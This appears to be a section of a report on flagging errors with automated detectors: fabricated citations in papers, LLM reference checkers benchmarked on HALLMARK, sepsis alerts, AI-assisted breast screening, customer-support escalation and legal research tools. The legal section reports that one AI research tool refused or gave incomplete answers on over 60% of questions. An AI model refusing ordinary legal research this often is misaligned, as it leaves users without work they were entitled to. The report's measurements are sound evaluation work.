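*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked the references in accepted papers from four machine learning and computer security conferences. A reference failed only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed. But proceedings are large and failures cluster, so about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

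In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). None of the 939 citations flagged in the first audit was an invented reference.

The errors arose when the software extracted references from PDF files. If the space after a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) disappeared, the software joined the identifier to the text that followed, failed to find the result, and recorded it as invented. It also treated fragments of tables as citations. It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the inventions İlter later found.

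The second audit took the references from the authors' source files. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, software confirmed 8,645 and identified 41 as real works with a faulty identifier. İlter reviewed the remaining 326 with help from an AI assistant and judged 13 to be fabricated, or 0.14% of the total. Precision in the review queue was 4%, with 24 false alarms for every fabricated reference, even though the false-positive rate was only about 3.5%. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers.

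Most of the inventions were hard to recognise. Nine combined parts of real publications, such as a real system's name with made-up authors and a different conference. Two of these carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so checking only the identifier would have seemed to confirm them. No second person independently checked İlter's verdicts. Even if all four unresolved cases were inventions, the rate would be 0.19%.

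### HALLMARK's test of reference checkers

The benchmark HALLMARK gives the missing recall and false-positive rates. It contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are valid and mostly cite papers from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the invalid ones by altering real references, for example by swapping author lists or changing a word or two in a title, or by having a language model invent plausible ones. Another 108 came from real incidents. The set covers 14 types of error.

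They tested thirteen independent tools. Twelve are language models that judge a reference without looking anything up, and the thirteenth only checks whether the DOI exists. False-positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The table shows some of the results on the main test split. The first precision column uses the 2% base rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, and the second applies the same formula to İlter's 0.14%.

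| Tool | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4.3% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 16% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 11% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| bibtex-updater (designed with the benchmark) | 82% | 5.1% | 25% | 2.2% |
| Two-stage check (designed with the benchmark) | 99% | 3.7% | 35% | 3.6% |

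Even the most precise independent tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, misses half of the invented references and raises about five false alarms for each one it catches at a 2% base rate. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers with 50 references each, and 0.14% of the million references are invented. Gemini would catch about 670 of the 1,400 invented references and wrongly flag about 50,000 real ones. If false alarms were independent, a conference that rejected papers on the flag alone would reject 92% of the papers with no invented references.

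The last column is only a rough guide because HALLMARK's count of hallucinated citations includes some real works cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference, while İlter's count leaves those out. This choice also affects the ranking, since bibtex-updater did better than the two-stage check when Kim and colleagues treated flags on four such error types as false accusations.

Even with up to five database lookups per reference, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 48% of the good references, while catching 97% of the bad ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked the paper, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues isolated this effect by matching titles in three databases. When they flagged every reference missing from at least one database, they wrongly flagged 73% of the good ones. Flagging only those missing from all three cut this to 4.9%, but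 the share of bad references caught fell from 84% to 25%, because many bad references use the title of a real paper.

The two-stage check avoids most of this by using the language model sparingly. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, looks for missing papers and for contradictions between the reference and the database records. It settled 882 of 1,119 references alone and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make further lookups. The system then flagged whatever neither stage could verify. Kim and colleagues built bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat these results as an upper limit. On a second split the FPR rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, which would lower precision at a 2% base rate from 35% to about 26%.

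They advise choosing a tool according to who reads the flags. A conference with few reviewers needs a low false-positive rate. Higher recall is worth having if a missed fabrication would do serious harm and people have time for the extra checks. Any choice needs regular retesting, because the same tools' error rates varied greatly with the prompt and the date.

### What the human review costs

Scanning is cheap, but checking the flagged citations takes a lot of labor. Russinovich and colleagues put one conference-wide scan at about four cents per paper, so 20,000 papers would cost about 800 dollars. For *GhostCite* (2026), an audit of 56,381 published papers, sixteen trained research assistants spent about a month reviewing the citations that software had flagged. Two researchers then reviewed every citation the assistants had marked as invalid.

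In the same audit, reviewers looked for errors the software had missed by checking 400 citations it had passed, and they found no further invalid ones. This is weak evidence of high recall. If only 0.14% of citations are invented, a random sample of 400 would contain at least one only about 43% of the time, even if the software had caught nothing.

### Hospital alerts and breast screening

Flags have been used for longer in medicine, where they come from models that score patients or images rather than text. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside test published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis.

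At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalised patients. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, and the model missed two thirds of all patients with sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the sepsis patients who had an alert. An alert could have helped just 7% of the sepsis patients, those with an alert who had not received antibiotics in time.

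For this case, the normal model from the section on AUROC predicts a recall of 31% from an AUROC of 0.63 and an FPR of 17%, close to the measured 33%. It also predicts that a better detector, with an AUROC of 0.80 and the same FPR, would have raised recall to about 59%, but that roughly four alerts in five would still have been false. Epic released a revised version of its detector in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, in line with the earlier advice to calibrate on local traffic.

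A score also worked well in breast screening, where the base rate is even lower. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each image from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images with the highest score and one read the rest, with the software's marks available to them.

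Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in the AI group and 1.4% in the ordinary group. Results published in 2026 covered cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a measure of what screening misses. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the ordinary group, so the reduction in readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

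The two systems used their scores very differently. Epic's score was used to interrupt clinicians about patients they were already treating. The Swedish score determined whether a second radiologist read an image, and at least one radiologist read every image whatever its score. A cancer with a low score therefore missed only the second reading, while a healthy breast with a high score took a few more minutes to read before anyone called the woman back. About 30% of the women called back in the AI group had cancer, compared with well under 1% of those screened.

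Most of the evidence on language models that write or interpret clinical text still comes from benchmarks. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* compared nine detectors on five models that answer questions about images of the gut. A classifier reading the models' activations had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model, while the best of the other eight detectors had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81.

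These figures are promising for activation-based detectors, but no hospital used the flags. The classifier had also trained on other images from the same collection. Epic's model lost much of its reported accuracy when outsiders tested it, and something similar could happen here.

### Customer service

Companies that use language models to answer customers have published better operating data than most. The system most like those in this report is at the technology company T-Tech, where a model handles support cases by clicking, filling in forms and writing messages. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe how a second model, the critic, scores each important action before the first model takes it. If the score is below a threshold, the system hands the case to an operator and resumes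 once the operator has dealt with the step.

The critic learned from operators' decisions to accept or correct the model's suggestions. The company sets the threshold so that operators would accept a required share of the approved actions, such as 90%. In an offline test, the critic's precision was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of a baseline using the model's own confidence. That is a fairly small gain for a component that needs its own labels. The labels are also noisy, since about 37% of the operators' rejections reflected personal preference or optional steps rather than mistakes.

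In live use, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Operators' active time per customer fell to 139 seconds, from 227 in a comparison group with no automation, and blind ratings of correctness showed no significant change. An earlier version, which still needed operators' approval, saved 16% of their time compared with an existing chatbot with scripted steps. Operators accepted more than 80% of the suggested clicks and transfers but only 51% of the suggested messages, so free text remained the main obstacle.

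A second T-Tech system answers questions about referral bonuses. It drafts a reply, checks it against the rules and customer records it has retrieved, and then answers, asks a question or hands over to an operator (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*). In an eight-day randomised test with roughly 17,500 conversations per group, the system closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the old scripted bot.

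A conversation may close because the customer gave up, so the other measures matter more. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found an error of some kind in 9.3% of the new system's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. In a separate sample of 722, they found critical errors in 0.7%, below the company's limit of 5%.

It is unclear how much of this came from checking the draft, because the test compared whole systems. In a separate offline test with GPT-5.5, adding the check lowered the share of answers with unsupported or rule-breaking content from 17.5% to 15.8%, but it also lowered the share that addressed the customer's need from 86.0% to 82.9%. Training seems to have mattered more. In an earlier live trial, two versions of the in-house model closed similar shares of conversations, 82.2% and 84.4%, but their critical error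 rates were 3.1% and 0.9%.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run by Alibaba, on when an AI agent should hand over to a person. It covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. The agent handled some standard requests, less than a tenth of all chats, while a monitoring algorithm checked for signs of failure and passed risky chats to the worker supervising them. Workers could also step in on their own judgement.

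Chats became shorter on average and customers came back about the same issue roughly as often as before, but ratings of the chats open to the AI fell substantially. The outcome depended on why the algorithm raised the flag. When the problem was beyond the AI's ability, workers who took over maintained the quality of service. When the customer was already frustrated, they were less successful, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Workers who stepped in before the customer's mood worsened did better, so a flag based on the customer's anger may be accurate but come too late to help.

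Counting escalation messages can also mislead. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compares two designs of a live assistant, with about 1,300 users each. With the new design, the assistant offered to connect the user to a person in 2.49% of turns, down from 9.56%. But the rate at which users reached a person, which an operator needs for planning staff numbers, barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

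Error rates before any flagging also differ widely between services. In an internal field test of a Korean financial chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty in some way. Based on an inspection of 434 of these, *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that 21.9% of all answers contained a hallucination. At that base rate, about two thirds of the flags from a detector with 72% recall and a 10% FPR would be correct, so it could be quite practical here even though it would overwhelm a conference's reviewers.

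Some claims go well beyond the evidence. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes six layers of checks for business systems. According to its discussion, some errors will still escape, and its experiments do not establish any hallucination rate in production. It bounds the escape rate by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which works only if the layers fail independently. But by the paper's own account, the language model used as a judge tends to share the errors of the model it judges.

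### Legal research

Legal services have published much less about their operations, and the strongest evidence comes from an outside test of products sold in 2024. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, companies that had promised in their marketing to avoid or eliminate invented citations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. One of them, Ask Practical Law AI, also refused or gave incomplete answers on more than 60%, so frequent refusals did not ensure that the remaining answers were sound.

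These tests evaluated finished products, not their internal flags, and current versions may be much better. Without published refusal and error rates from vendors, a law firm has to measure both on its own questions. It has good reason to do so because courts hold the lawyer responsible. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then defended the cases as real.

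### Who bears the cost of a false alarm?

The cases differ in how common errors are, but they differ at least as much in what happens after a wrong flag.

| Case | Base rate | Flags that were right | Cost of a false alarm | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 0.14% of references (İlter) | 4% of İlter's review queue | A manual search; a lost paper or a ban if reviewers also err | Reviewers, then authors |
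| Sepsis alerts | 7% of hospital stays | 12% | An interruption, perhaps needless tests or drugs | Clinicians and patients |
| Breast screening | Under 1% of women | About 30% of callbacks, after a radiologist's reading | Further tests and worry | The woman called back |
| Support actions at T-Tech | Not published | Not published | A few moments of an operator's time | The company |

The company in the last row pays the wages of operators who handle false alarms and can see how much it spends on them. It therefore has a reason to measure false alarms and, when they become too frequent, to lower the score an action needs, so that fewer sound actions go to an operator. The errors its system misses affect the company much less directly, because they reach customers who may never notice them. Expert review of a random sample, as at T-Tech, matters most for these missed errors.

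A conference is in nearly the opposite position. It wants to keep invented references out of its proceedings, but a wrong accusation would do the most harm to an author who had no say in the threshold. Since the flag is usually wrong, several rounds of human review and a right of appeal are reasonable safeguards. They protect authors only if the reviewers stay careful after dozens of false alarms, and research on people who watch for rare signals gives some reason to doubt that they will.

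Having authors run the check before submission would reduce the burden on everyone. An author whose real reference is wrongly flagged can usually find the paper within a minute and risks nothing by looking. Russinovich and colleagues released their checker, RefChecker, for routine use before publication. It costs a few cents per paper, so an author could run it on every draft.
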